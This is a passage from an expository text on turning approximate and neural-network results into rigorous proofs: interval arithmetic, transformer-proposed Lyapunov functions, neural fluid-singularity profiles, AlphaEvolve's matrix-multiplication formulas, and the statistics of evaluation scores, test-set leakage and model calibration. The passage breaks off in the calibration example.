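An approximate number can support an exact claim. The square of 1.414 is 1.999396, which is less than 2, and the square of 1.415 is 2.002225, which is greater than 2. Because x² is continuous, it must equal 2 for some x between 1.414 and 1.415. This interval is an enclosure of √2, meaning that it provably contains the exact value.

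A confidence interval looks similar but is a weaker claim. Suppose we estimate π by picking 10,000 random points in a square and counting how many fall inside the largest circle that fits in it. The 95% confidence interval is about ±0.03. If a hundred people did this independently, we would expect about five to get an interval that doesn't contain π, and those five couldn't tell from their own samples.

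Archimedes instead compared a circle with two polygons of 96 sides, one inside it and one outside. He proved that π lies between 223/71 and 22/7, or between about 3.1408 and 3.1429. This interval is narrower, and it is certain to contain π.

Computers produce enclosures with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. For example:

[1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7]

[1, 2] − [3, 5] = [−4, −1]

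If x lies in [1, 2] and y lies in [3, 5], the smallest possible value of x − y is 1 − 5 = −4 and the largest is 2 − 3 = −1. For a product, the program multiplies each endpoint of one interval by each endpoint of the other and keeps the smallest and largest results. When it has to round, it rounds the lower endpoint down and the upper endpoint up. With three digits, 1/3 becomes [0.333, 0.334].

The method can also prove an inequality for infinitely many values at once. For example, for all x between 0 and 1, both factors of x(1 − x) lie in [0, 1], so the product does too. This bound is correct but loose, since the largest value of the product is 0.25. It is loose because the method allows for both factors being 1, which can't happen at the same x.

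Cutting the range into smaller pieces lowers the upper limit. With ten equal pieces, the highest upper limit comes from [0.4, 0.5], where 1 − x lies in [0.5, 0.6] and the product is at most 0.3. With a hundred pieces, the limit falls to 0.255. The calculation covers every point in every piece, including any narrow spike that a test at random points could miss.

With enough digits, interval arithmetic shows that e^(π√163) is not the integer it almost equals, because the enclosure excludes that integer. But like comparing functions at more and more points, it usually can't prove that two numbers are equal, because an enclosure of their difference nearly always contains numbers other than zero.

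### From a small residual to a true solution

A small residual doesn't show that a solution exists. Putting x = 0 into x² + 0.000001 = 0 leaves a residual of one millionth, but no real number solves the equation. A proof also needs a stability bound, which limits how far the approximate answer can be from the nearest exact solution.

For x² = 2, the approximation 1.414 leaves a residual of 0.000604. To the right of 1.414, x² grows at a rate of at least 2.828, so it reaches 2 before x has increased by 0.000604/2.828, or about 0.000214. The root therefore lies between 1.414 and 1.414214.

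Proofs about complicated equations often follow the same pattern. Let δ be a proved upper limit on the residual. Suppose that, if we treat the equation as linear near the approximation, a residual of size δ needs a correction of at most Kδ. The terms that this leaves out add at most Md² for a correction of size d. If there is a d for which

K(δ + Md²) ≤ d

then, under some further conditions, a fixed-point theorem guarantees a true solution within distance d of the approximation.

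With K = 10, M = 1 and δ = 0.001, we can take d = 0.02, because the left-hand side is 0.014. With δ = 0.01, no d works. The limit on δ for these values of K and M is 0.0025. If K is 1,000 instead, the limit drops to 0.00000025. The residual a proof can tolerate therefore depends on the problem, and an approximation that looks excellent on a graph may still have too large a residual.

### Lyapunov functions

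In some problems the answer is a formula and the proof consists of inequalities that must hold everywhere. Suppose that x and y change over time according to

x′ = −x + y, y′ = −y

The system is at rest when both are zero. It is stable if it stays near this point whenever it starts close enough to it. To prove this, consider the function V = x² + y², which is zero at the rest point and positive everywhere else. Its rate of change is

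V′ = 2x·x′ + 2y·y′ = −2x² + 2xy − 2y²

The term 2xy can be positive, so it isn't obvious that V always decreases. But we can rewrite the result as

V′ = −(x − y)² − x² − y²

Squares are never negative, so V decreases everywhere except at the rest point. The system can't return to a higher value of V, just as a marble slowed by friction can't roll out of a bowl.

A function like this is called a Lyapunov function, after Aleksandr Lyapunov, who proved in 1892 that a system with one is stable. It must be zero at the rest point, be positive everywhere else, grow without limit far away, and never increase as the system moves. Nobody knows a general method for finding one.

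In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) trained transformers to propose these functions. As with integrals, they made the problems from the answers. Their program picks a random function V, finds the direction in which V falls fastest, and builds a system that moves partly in that direction and partly in directions where V doesn't change. Moving only in the direction of fastest fall would also satisfy the conditions, but then the network could find V simply by integrating.

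A stable system has infinitely many Lyapunov functions, so the team checked the inequalities instead of comparing each answer with the stored one. For polynomial systems, a program tried to write −V′ as a sum of squares, as in the example above, and V minus a small positive polynomial as another. Anyone can check such an identity by multiplying out the squares. But the solvers work with rounded numbers, so a strict proof also needs exact coefficients or a proved bound on the rounding error.

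This check can also miss correct answers, because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares. The standard example is x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y². It is never negative because the average of the first three terms is at least their geometric mean, x²y², but it is not a sum of squares of polynomials.

For other systems, the team searched numerically for points that violate the required inequalities. They also used a solver called dReal, which uses interval arithmetic to show that no such points exist within a chosen distance of the rest point. This doesn't fully prove that a function is global, because the definition requires the inequalities to hold everywhere.

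Both types of solver sometimes run out of time. On functions that were correct by construction, the sum-of-squares check confirmed 89.6% within 10 minutes and 95.3% within an hour, while the dReal check confirmed 82.6% and 94.1%. Neither check rejected any of these functions. Alfarano and colleagues counted timeouts as failures, so their reported accuracy may be too low. Welleck and colleagues had counted timeouts as successes in their study of integrals.

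The main test used random systems of unknown stability. The team first removed the obviously unstable ones. The table shows the percentage of systems for which each method found a Lyapunov function. The transformer could propose up to 50 candidates.

| Type of system | Number tested | Sum-of-squares search | LyzNet | Best transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, 2–3 equations | 65,215 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 11.8 |
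| Polynomial, 2–5 equations | 60,412 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 10.1 |
| Other, 2–3 equations | 19,746 | – | 3.5 | 12.7 |

LyzNet is an earlier neural method that looks for functions valid in a limited region, so it wasn't designed for this task. The transformer's 12.7% in the last row is about 2,500 systems of a type for which no algorithm was known. Nobody knows how many of the remaining systems are stable, so we can't tell what share of the solvable problems this is.

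Proposing and checking 50 candidates took 13.9 seconds on average, compared with 935 seconds for the sum-of-squares search. Adding 1,000 of the checked answers to the training data raised the success rate on new random polynomial systems from 11.7% to 13.5% for systems of up to three equations, and from 9.6% to 11.9% for up to five.

A proved error limit can also let a neural network replace the system being studied. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) trained a network to approximate how a system moves, then had a solver search the whole region for a point where the error exceeded a limit ε. If the solver found one, they trained the network further. If it proved there was none, they studied a simpler system that follows the network but allows any disturbance of size up to ε. Every path of the original system is also a path of the simpler one, so if the simpler system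 can never reach a dangerous state, neither can the original. The simpler system may reach a dangerous state even when the original can't, because the disturbances also allow paths that the original never takes.

### Fluids that blow up

Neural networks have also produced approximate solutions for one of the hardest questions about fluids: whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where the speed or the rate at which it changes from place to place becomes infinite in a finite time. Mathematicians long wanted to know this for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, and the Navier–Stokes equations, which add friction.

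A simulation can't run all the way to infinity. Researchers avoid this by looking for a flow that keeps its shape while it shrinks and speeds up. A simple equation shows how this works. The solution of u′ = u² that starts at 1 is u = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. If we write u = Φ/(1 − t) for an unknown constant Φ, both sides of the equation contain the factor 1/(1 − t)², and dividing by it leaves

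Φ = Φ²

So Φ = 1 gives the solution that blows up, and we found it without computing anything infinite. For a fluid, Φ is a smooth function of position, called a profile, and its equation is much harder to solve.

Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, represented such profiles with small neural networks. Training adjusts the networks' parameters to reduce the residual of the equations at many points, without using solved examples. The team, which included researchers from Google DeepMind, used an optimization method that requires too much computation for large networks. In some cases, they trained a second network to correct the first one's remaining error.

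They studied the one-dimensional CCF model, flow through a porous material such as soil, and the Boussinesq equations. When the fluid has a boundary, the Boussinesq equations closely resemble the Euler equations for a fluid that rotates symmetrically around an axis. The table gives the orders of magnitude of the largest residuals they found.

| Equations | Solutions | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|
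| CCF | Stable and first unstable | 10⁻¹³ |
| CCF | Second unstable | 10⁻⁷ |
| Porous material | Stable and three unstable | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Boussinesq | Stable and three unstable | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

A stable singularity still forms if the starting conditions change slightly, while an unstable one requires perfectly tuned conditions. An earlier neural network for the Boussinesq equations had an error of about 10⁻³, which Wang and colleagues describe as too large for a proof. They consider 10⁻¹³ small enough for the CCF equations.

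The team measured the residual on a dense grid of points, and it could be larger between them, so these figures are not yet proved bounds. A computer-assisted proof uses interval arithmetic to bound the residual everywhere, and it also needs a stability bound. *Analytic finite-rank corrections for singularly weighted estimates in a computer-assisted proof* (2026) describes connecting the numerical profile to a strong enough stability theory as the fundamental difficulty.

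Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou made that connection for the Euler equations in a cylinder. Guo Luo and Hou had published simulations in 2014 that suggested a singularity at the wall, and a neural network later found its approximate profile. Chen and Hou then proved that flows starting close enough to an approximate profile stay close to it, in coordinates that shrink with the flow, until the singularity forms. According to the survey *Singularity Formation* (2026), they computed their own profile by following the rescaled equations over time until the shape stopped changing, rather than using the neural network's.

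In September 2025, Wang and colleagues wrote that a proof based on the first unstable CCF solution was in preparation. *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025) gave a method for computing other unstable solutions, which have very steep gradients, to nearly the full precision of the computer's arithmetic. But according to Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*, published in mid-2026, a proof for the new Euler candidates might take years.

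According to the same article, Wang and colleagues had suggested that highly unstable solutions were good candidates to survive added friction, which would have led to the Navier–Stokes equations. In February 2026, however, three mathematicians showed that practically no Euler singularity with symmetry around an axis survives it.

The cylinder's wall also helps the singularity form, and mathematicians wanted an example in a fluid without walls. Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026), in *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³*, used a neural network to find an approximate profile for that case. They present the profile as evidence of a singularity and reduce the missing stability proof to a large but finite list of estimates.

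By then, other methods had answered the main question. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity when a smooth force acts on it. The company's AI system had also settled the question for the Euler equations without any force. The Navier–Stokes proof is analytical and comes with a Lean version, so it doesn't depend on an approximate profile.

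Mathematicians may want another proof even when a computer-assisted one exists. *Asymptotically self-similar finite-time blowups of the generalized Constantin–Lax–Majda model* (2026) gives a purely analytical proof for a one-dimensional model of the flow at the cylinder's wall. A computer-assisted proof had established the result earlier, but the paper notes that most readers would find the earlier proof's detailed numerical estimates hard to follow and reproduce.

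### Rounding to an exact identity

Sometimes we can turn an approximate answer into an exact one by guessing which exact numbers it is close to. Suppose we want to calculate ac, ad + bc and bd from the numbers a, b, c and d. The obvious way takes four multiplications. A numerical search for a way to do it with three might find the products ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d), and suggest

ad + bc ≈ 0.9998(a + b)(c + d) − 1.0003ac − 0.9999bd

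Rounding the coefficients to 1, −1 and −1 gives a formula that we can check by multiplying out:

(a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd = ad + bc

This holds for all values of a, b, c and d. The numerical search only suggested the formula, so its rounding errors no longer matter.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used this approach to find faster ways to multiply matrices. Its language models repeatedly rewrite a program, and the system keeps the versions that score best. For this problem, the programs searched numerically for formulas with few multiplications. Before scoring a formula, the evaluator rounded each coefficient to the nearest whole or half number and tested whether the rounded formula was exactly correct.

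The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The usual method needs 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice gives 49 for 4 × 4 matrices.

Such a method consists of 2,304 coefficients, because each of the 48 products combines 16 entries from one matrix with 16 from the other and contributes to 16 entries of the result. The method is correct if these coefficients satisfy 4,096 equations, each requiring a certain sum to be exactly 0 or 1. If the coefficients are whole or half numbers, a computer can check every equation without rounding.

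If the check fails after rounding, an exact formula may still exist with other coefficients, such as thirds or square roots. But it is also possible that there is nothing exact to find. Suppose we need only ac and ad + bc. Using the two products ac and (a + εb)(c + εd), where ε is a small number, we can calculate

((a + εb)(c + εd) − ac)/ε = ad + bc + εbd

We can make the extra term εbd as small as we like, so the residual can get arbitrarily close to zero. But ε can't be zero, because the formula divides by it. No exact formula computes both results with only two such products.

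## Accuracy on a test set and its confidence interval

The checks described so far examine one answer at a time. When nobody can run such a check, people often rely on the system's record on other problems. With 50 candidates per problem, the network of Lample and Charton solved 99.7% of 5,000 backward-generated integrals. Authors often put a confidence interval around such a score, and readers can easily mistake the interval for a statement about the particular answer they are reading.

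### What the interval describes

If someone had drawn another 5,000 problems from the same generator, the network might have failed on 9 of them, or on 21. A confidence interval measures this luck of the draw. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of testing language models, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an infinite population of possible questions. The aim is to estimate the average score over that whole population. If a system gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of the score is

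√(p(1 − p)/n)

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of p. For p = 0.997 and n = 5,000, the standard error is 0.077 percentage points, so the interval runs from 99.55% to 99.85%. The Wilson interval (1927), which works better for scores near 100%, runs from 99.51% to 99.82%.

As with the estimate of π from random points, the 95% describes how often the method produces an interval containing the true value over many samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that readers commonly mistake it for the probability that one particular interval contains that value.

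Applying the interval to a single answer is a bigger mistake, because the same interval describes the 15 failures and the 4,985 successes. A larger test doesn't help. If the network had scored 99.7% on five million problems, the interval would shrink to between 99.695% and 99.705%, but it would not identify which 15,000 answers were wrong or missing.

### When a test finds no failures

If a system gets every question right, p is 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero. The interval then runs from 100% to 100%, as if the test had proved that the system never fails. Bowyer and colleagues found intervals of zero width on a real test with 20 questions.

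The rule of three gives a better answer when a test finds no failures. It puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n, where n is the number of independent problems tested. If the true failure rate is q, the probability of no failures is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nq) and falls to 5% when nq is about 3. For 5,000 problems, the upper limit is about 0.06%, or one in 1,667.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests. It calculates that supporting a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 takes about 2,995 trials without a failure, and a rate of at most one in a million takes about three million. In an earlier example, two random evaluations of polynomials of degree 20 limited the chance of missing a difference to 0.0000000004. Supporting an error rate that low with a test set would take 7.5 billion problems without a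 failure, and the result would hold only for problems drawn in the same way.

Tests on this scale are becoming possible for narrow types of problem. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports tests of language models on templates, each a school word problem with many variants, with an evaluation size of one million per template. On one template, the estimated failure rate was 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.0328% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Where a model never failed on a template, the paper gives an upper limit of 0.00053% on its failure rate. That limit applies only to variants of that template, and a different word problem may be much harder for the same model.

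The rule also assumes that the test would have detected a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that a drug may have harmful effects even if none were detected, and tells reviewers to ask how thorough the search for them was. In mathematics, a checker that accepts some wrong answers can make a test look free of failures.

### Problems from another generator

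The condition that problems are "drawn in the same way" matters a lot. Lample and Charton trained networks on different combinations of their three generators and tested each network on problems from all three. The table shows the percentage of problems each network solved with 50 candidates.

| Training problems | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
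| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The network trained on backward problems solved 99.7% of new backward problems but only 27.5% of forward ones, and failed on functions as simple as x⁵ sin(x). In its training examples the answer was usually shorter than the problem, while in forward problems the answer is usually longer. The confidence interval around 99.7% is correct for backward problems but doesn't apply to forward ones, where accuracy was 72 points lower.

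Training on all three generators removed most of the gap. In *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions*, Barket, England and Gerhard (2023) doubt that this solves the problem, because the network may have learned only the patterns of each generator. If so, testing on a fourth generator could reveal another gap.

Still, a network can solve kinds of problems that are missing from its training data. The one trained on forward problems was given only functions that SymPy can integrate, yet it also integrated some that SymPy can't, such as x²(tan²(x) + 1) + 2x·tan(x) + 1, the derivative of x²·tan(x) + x.

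### What the test problems had in common

Davis objected to the test set behind the comparison with Mathematica, Maple and Matlab, which contained only backward problems. Differentiating a nested formula makes it much longer. For example, the derivative of sin(sin(sin(x))) is

cos(x) · cos(sin(x)) · cos(sin(sin(x)))

Three functions have become six, and n nested sines produce n(n + 1)/2. The test therefore consisted largely of very long expressions with much shorter antiderivatives. Davis called this a niche category that the makers of Mathematica had little reason to prioritize.

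He also suspected that the network relied on accidental regularities. A program that differentiates f(g(h(x))) multiplies three factors and will probably always write them in the same order. The network might do much worse with one of the other five orders, but nobody had tested this. The test set also contained no sums of a forward problem and a backward problem, and no simple functions written in a complicated form, such as the sum of squares that equals 1.

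Every differential equation in the test set had a solution made of elementary functions. Mathematica also searches for solutions that use special functions, such as Bessel functions, so its search space was much larger.

Davis proposed the narrower claim that the network outperforms Mathematica and Matlab on enormously complex functions of x that have a much shorter elementary antiderivative whose only constants are integers from −5 to 5. The restriction on constants is slightly too strict, because Welleck and colleagues later found larger integers in the training data. A few were above 1,000, although 99.4% of the positive integers were between 1 and 100.

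Many test problems also closely resembled training problems. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?*, Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues (2019) replaced every number in the integration problems with the same symbol and ignored plus and minus signs. Under this rule, 3x²cos(x) and 5x²cos(x) are the same problem. Only 75% of the backward test problems, 35% of the forward ones and 24% of the by-parts ones had no match in the training data.

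Barket and colleagues describe this as possible data leakage, meaning that the training data reveals some of the test. They suggest testing on collections that people built for other purposes. Maple's developers keep 47,745 integrals, partly from users' requests and bug reports, of which 8,174 are elementary functions with elementary antiderivatives. The developers of Rubi, a rule-based integrator, compiled another 72,000 problems.

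A test problem that nearly duplicates a training problem still requires the right arithmetic, so a high score on such problems doesn't come from memory alone. But that score is weak evidence of accuracy on formulas with a new shape.

### Fewer independent problems than it seems

Similar problems within a test also make the confidence interval too narrow. If a system solves 3x²cos(x), it will probably solve 5x²cos(x) too, so the second problem adds little information. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect with a small language model and templates of school word problems. Scores on repeated tests of 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates.

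The usual 95% interval was about as wide with ten templates as with 100, but it contained the true average 51% of the time with ten and 99% of the time with 100.

A standard formula from survey research predicts how much similar problems widen the spread. With m problems from each template and a correlation ρ between problems from the same template, the standard deviation grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

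Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74. With ten problems per template, the factor is 2.8, so 100 problems are equivalent to about 13 independent ones. The measured factor was larger, about 3.5, because the test with 100 templates used a large share of the available templates, which made its scores vary unusually little.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related questions. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, this adjustment raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

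### Simple functions and small changes

Welleck and colleagues tested how well the network solved problems that follow the same rules as ones it could already solve. They used the version trained on all three generators, which had solved between 95.6% and 99.6% of the original test problems with ten candidate answers per problem. They first tested seven types of simple function, choosing the coefficients k₁ and k₂ at random between 1 and 100. They then took held-out problems f that the network had solved and changed each one slightly. The table shows the percentage of failures.

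| Problem | Top answer | 10 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁x | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| k₁ln(k₂x) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| k₁x⁴² | 45.5 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| k₁exp(k₂x) | 30.3 | 20.8 | 15.4 |
| k₁sin(k₂x) | 29.7 | 19.6 | 6.6 |
| k₁cos(k₂x) | 28.2 | 20.7 | 10.6 |
| k₁tan(k₂x) | 24.2 | 17.4 | 13.9 |
| k · f | 16.3 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| f/k | 13.7 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| f + ln(x) | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| f + eˣ | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

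The network integrated logarithms perfectly because it only had to copy the coefficients into a fixed formula, k₁x(ln(k₂x) − 1). It had also learned to divide k₁ by 2 when integrating k₁x. Most of the other functions require dividing by different numbers. The network integrated 26x⁴² correctly as (26/43)x⁴³, but for 88x⁴² it gave 8x⁴³ instead of (88/43)x⁴³.

A wider beam helps only if the candidates can be checked, and how much it helps depends on the function. For k₁x⁴², 50 candidates always included a right answer. For k₁cos(k₂x), 50 candidates reduced the failures from 28.2% to 10.6%, and 500 reduced them to 0.1%.

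These percentages are also averages over a particular choice of problems. Choosing coefficients evenly between 1 and 100 is arbitrary, and a calculus textbook would use smaller numbers. But with 50 candidates, the same network fails on 0.3% of backward problems and 10.6% of problems of the form k₁cos(k₂x), so the failure rate depends heavily on the choice of problems.

### Sums of solved problems

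The antiderivative of a sum is the sum of the antiderivatives, so anyone who can integrate two functions can integrate their sum. Welleck and colleagues added together functions that the network had integrated correctly one at a time. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of failures for the top answer, followed by the percentage with 50 candidates.

| Functions added | Two | Three | Four |
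|---|---|---|---|
| Simple functions with coefficients | 29.2 / 8.6 | 61.0 / 23.8 | 60.0 / 23.1 |
| Powers and roots of x | 84.9 / 70.8 | 99.5 / 91.3 | 99.8 / 86.2 |
| Held-out problems | 15.0 / 6.8 | 43.6 / 21.5 | 79.2 / 52.5 |

For example, the network correctly integrated x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ separately, but for their sum it returned x²⁰⁵/205. The powers in this group went up to 1,000, and such large numbers are rare in the training data, which may explain why the group did worst. The held-out problems are a fairer test, since the team kept each sum within the length of the training problems, but the network still failed on 15% of the sums of two such problems. A program could avoid these failures by splitting each sum and giving the network one part at a time.

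The top answer also failed more often on longer problems. It failed 17.2% of the time when the team raised the generator's limit from 15 operations to 25, and 59.2% of the time when they raised it to 35.

### Searching for failures

The team also wrote a program called SAGGA that looks for failures automatically. It uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a collection of candidates over many rounds of random change and selection:

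1. The program starts with a few problems, such as 1, x and x² + x + 1.
2. It changes each one at random, for instance by replacing a number or adding a term.
3. It gives the new problems to the network and saves those that the network gets wrong, with a preference for short ones.
4. It sorts the problems into groups of similar ones and starts the next round from the best in each group, so that the search doesn't keep finding the same failure.

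Each round took about four minutes on one graphics processor, and three or four rounds were usually enough to find 1,000 failures. Some of the failed problems were very simple. The network could integrate the constant −103, but for −104 it returned x² + 2x − (x + 25)², which simplifies to −48x − 625 instead of −104x. It integrated 2x⁴² + 21 correctly but not 2x⁴² + 22.

Other discoveries are weaker evidence of the network's lack of skill. The program found xˣ and sin(4x)/x, which have no elementary antiderivative, so the network couldn't have written a correct answer. The search also looks for failures deliberately, so it can show that failures exist and what they look like, but not how common they are.

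### Right on 84.7% of pairs and 13 divisors

The choice of test problems can also hide a regular pattern of errors. One of Charton's divisor models, which took pairs of numbers up to a million, written in base 10, as input, was right for 84.7% of random pairs. With 100,000 test pairs, the 95% confidence interval extends only about 0.2 percentage points to either side.

He then built a second test in which every divisor from 1 to 100 was equally common. The same model was right for only 13 of the 100 divisors: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100.

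Both results are correct. The probability that two random whole numbers have greatest common divisor k is 6/(π²k²), so the correct answer is 1 for 61% of pairs and 2 for another 15%. A model that always answers 1 would score 61%. The probabilities for the 13 divisors add up to 84.3%, close to the measured accuracy.

The model makes errors because it has learned a list of numbers and outputs the largest one that divides both inputs. It therefore outputs 5 when the greatest common divisor is 15, 4 when it is 36, and 1 when it is 7. The model gave the same output for 99.9% of pairs with the same greatest common divisor. All the numbers on the list are products of 2s and 5s, because in base 10 you can tell from a number's last digits whether such a product divides it.

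For a pair whose greatest common divisor is 15, the chance of a right answer is therefore close to zero, not 84.7%. Charton could work this out because he knew the right answers and the mathematics behind them. A user who sees only the output 5 can't tell whether the greatest common divisor is 5 or 15.

Training on data in which small numbers appeared as often as large ones raised the base-10 model's accuracy on random pairs by 13 points, to 97.6%. It also nearly quadrupled the number of divisors the model got right, to 48 of the 100.

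### Comparing systems

Confidence intervals are the right tool for deciding whether one system really does better than another on a given type of problem, or was just lucky with the sample. For two separate scores, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

On 500 backward integrals, the network's first answer was right 98.4% of the time, and Mathematica solved 84.0%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 11.0 to 17.8 points, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the network's lead. On first-order differential equations, the network scored 81.2% and Mathematica 77.2%. The interval for that difference runs from −1.0 to 9.0 points, so the result doesn't establish which system is better. Davis's objection is about the choice of problems, which neither interval accounts for.

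When both systems answer the same questions, Miller recommends a more precise method: subtract one system's score from the other's on each question, then calculate the standard error of the mean difference. Both systems tend to score well on the same questions, and the subtraction cancels this shared variation. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the mean difference is half what it would be with separate sets of questions.

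The same guide gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. If the differences on individual questions have a standard deviation of a third of a mark, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three percentage points requires 969 independent questions. The number required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a difference of one point takes about 8,700.

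Many newer tests are much smaller, because expert questions are expensive to write. Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual formula for tests with thousands of questions but argue against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred. In their simulations with 100 questions, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true average only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower with smaller samples. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, either of which takes only a few lines of code. The Bayesian interval is computed by starting with an assumption about which scores are plausible and updating it with the results.

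Related questions are harder to handle in a small test. With only ten templates, even a method that took account of them produced intervals that contained the true average just 85% of the time. Qiu estimated the correlation from other questions beforehand and widened the interval accordingly, which raised the figure to between 93% and 98% for single attempts. When a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts was right, the widened interval still contained the true average only 76% of the time. Search-and-verify systems usually get their scores this way, so their error bars may need a different correction.

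## The model's confidence in a single answer

Amit and colleagues imagine a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets 42. The model scores 90% on algebra tests, but Bob wants to know whether 42 is correct. Models can also provide a measure of confidence in an individual answer. A transformer computes a probability for every sequence it generates, and a language model will usually give a confidence level if the user asks for one.

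### Why a formula has no error bar

If a kitchen scale accurate to within 2 grams shows 500 grams, the reading is probably a little off, but close enough for baking. Some mathematical answers can also be useful without being exact. Amit and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers up to a given limit. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, so 78,500 is wrong, but it is close enough for someone who needs the count only to within 100.

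An interval is useful when answers close to the right one are nearly as good. Formulas usually lack this property. Each of the last three formulas below differs from the first by one symbol, if each digit counts as a symbol:

| Formula | Derivative |
|---|---|
| (17/83)sin(83x) | 17cos(83x) |
| (17/83)cos(83x) | −17sin(83x) |
| (17/83)sin(88x) | about 18cos(88x) |
| (11/83)sin(83x) | 11cos(83x) |

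Only the first is an antiderivative of 17cos(83x), and the other three are equally wrong. Correct answers can also differ by several symbols, as (17/83)sin(83x) and (17/83)sin(83x) + 5 do. We can instead measure the distance between the values of two functions, but that gives an error bar for the values and doesn't show whether the formula is exact.

Whole numbers can have the same problem. If the greatest common divisor of two numbers is 18, then 17 is no better an answer than 5. The natural way to express uncertainty about such an answer is to give the probability that it is right.

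### What the model's score measures

The network's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each symbol. Each extra symbol multiplies the product by a number below 1, so long answers tend to get low probabilities. To compare candidates of different lengths, Lample and Charton scored each one by dividing the logarithm of this product by the number of symbols. A score of zero would mean the network gave every symbol a probability of 100%. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, note that dividing by length often works well but has little theoretical justification.

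Lample and Charton published the network's ten best candidates for the equation

162x log(x)y′ + 2y³ log(x)² − 81y log(x) + 81y = 0

All ten are valid solutions, and the table shows five of them. The last column gives the score as an average probability per symbol (the geometric mean).

| Candidate | Score | Per symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 9√x · √(1/log(x)) / √(c + 2x) | −0.047 | 95.4% |
| 9√x / (√(c + 2x) · √log(x)) | −0.056 | 94.6% |
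| 9√2 · √x · √(1/log(x)) / (2√(c + x)) | −0.115 | 89.1% |
| 9 / (√(c/x + 2) · √log(x)) | −0.144 | 86.6% |
| 9√x · √(1/(c log(x) + 2x log(x) + log(x))) | −0.232 | 79.3% |

The first two differ only in how they write the root of the logarithm. The third uses c where the first would have 2c, and the last uses c where the first would have c + 1. Since c can be any constant, they all describe the same family of solutions.

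Since all ten candidates are correct, the differences between their scores reflect only the probability the network assigns to each way of writing the answer. Small differences per symbol compound over the whole expression. If every candidate had 25 symbols, the first would have a total probability of 31% and the last 0.3%, and the ten probabilities would sum to 82%. A user who saw only the first candidate and its 31% might reject it, even though it is correct.

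Lample and Charton mention that widening the beam may replace a valid candidate with invalid ones that have higher scores. This can happen because a candidate's score is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, which does not depend on whether the formula satisfies the equation.

### Grouping equivalent answers

One remedy is to add up the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues use the question "What is the capital of France?" as an example. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 50%, "It's Paris" 40% and "London" 10%, grouping the first two raises the probability of Paris to 90%.

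Their method samples several answers and uses a smaller language model to decide which ones mean the same thing. Two answers count as the same if each implies the other. On 300 answers the team labelled by hand, the smaller model was right 92.7% of the time for one set of questions and 95.5% for another.

In mathematics, an equality test can group the answers, but it will sometimes fail to detect that two formulas are equal. The ten solutions above are harder to group because the program must also recognize that c in one formula corresponds to 2c in another. Substituting each formula into the equation would avoid this difficulty, but it would also prove the solutions correct, which would make the probability unnecessary.

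A simpler version counts how often the samples agree. If 38 of 50 sampled answers are equivalent, the agreement is 76%. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) notes that this version doesn't require the model's internal probabilities, which companies often keep private.

Agreement shows how consistently a model gives an answer, but the answer can still be wrong. Charton's divisor model gave the same answer for 99.9% of pairs with the same greatest common divisor, but it answered 5 when that divisor was 15.

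### Calibration

To interpret a confidence of 90%, we need to know how often the model was right when it gave that figure before. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with the observed frequency of right answers. Here is an invented example of a perfectly calibrated model:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | 300 | 210 | 90 |
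| 90% | 500 | 450 | 50 |

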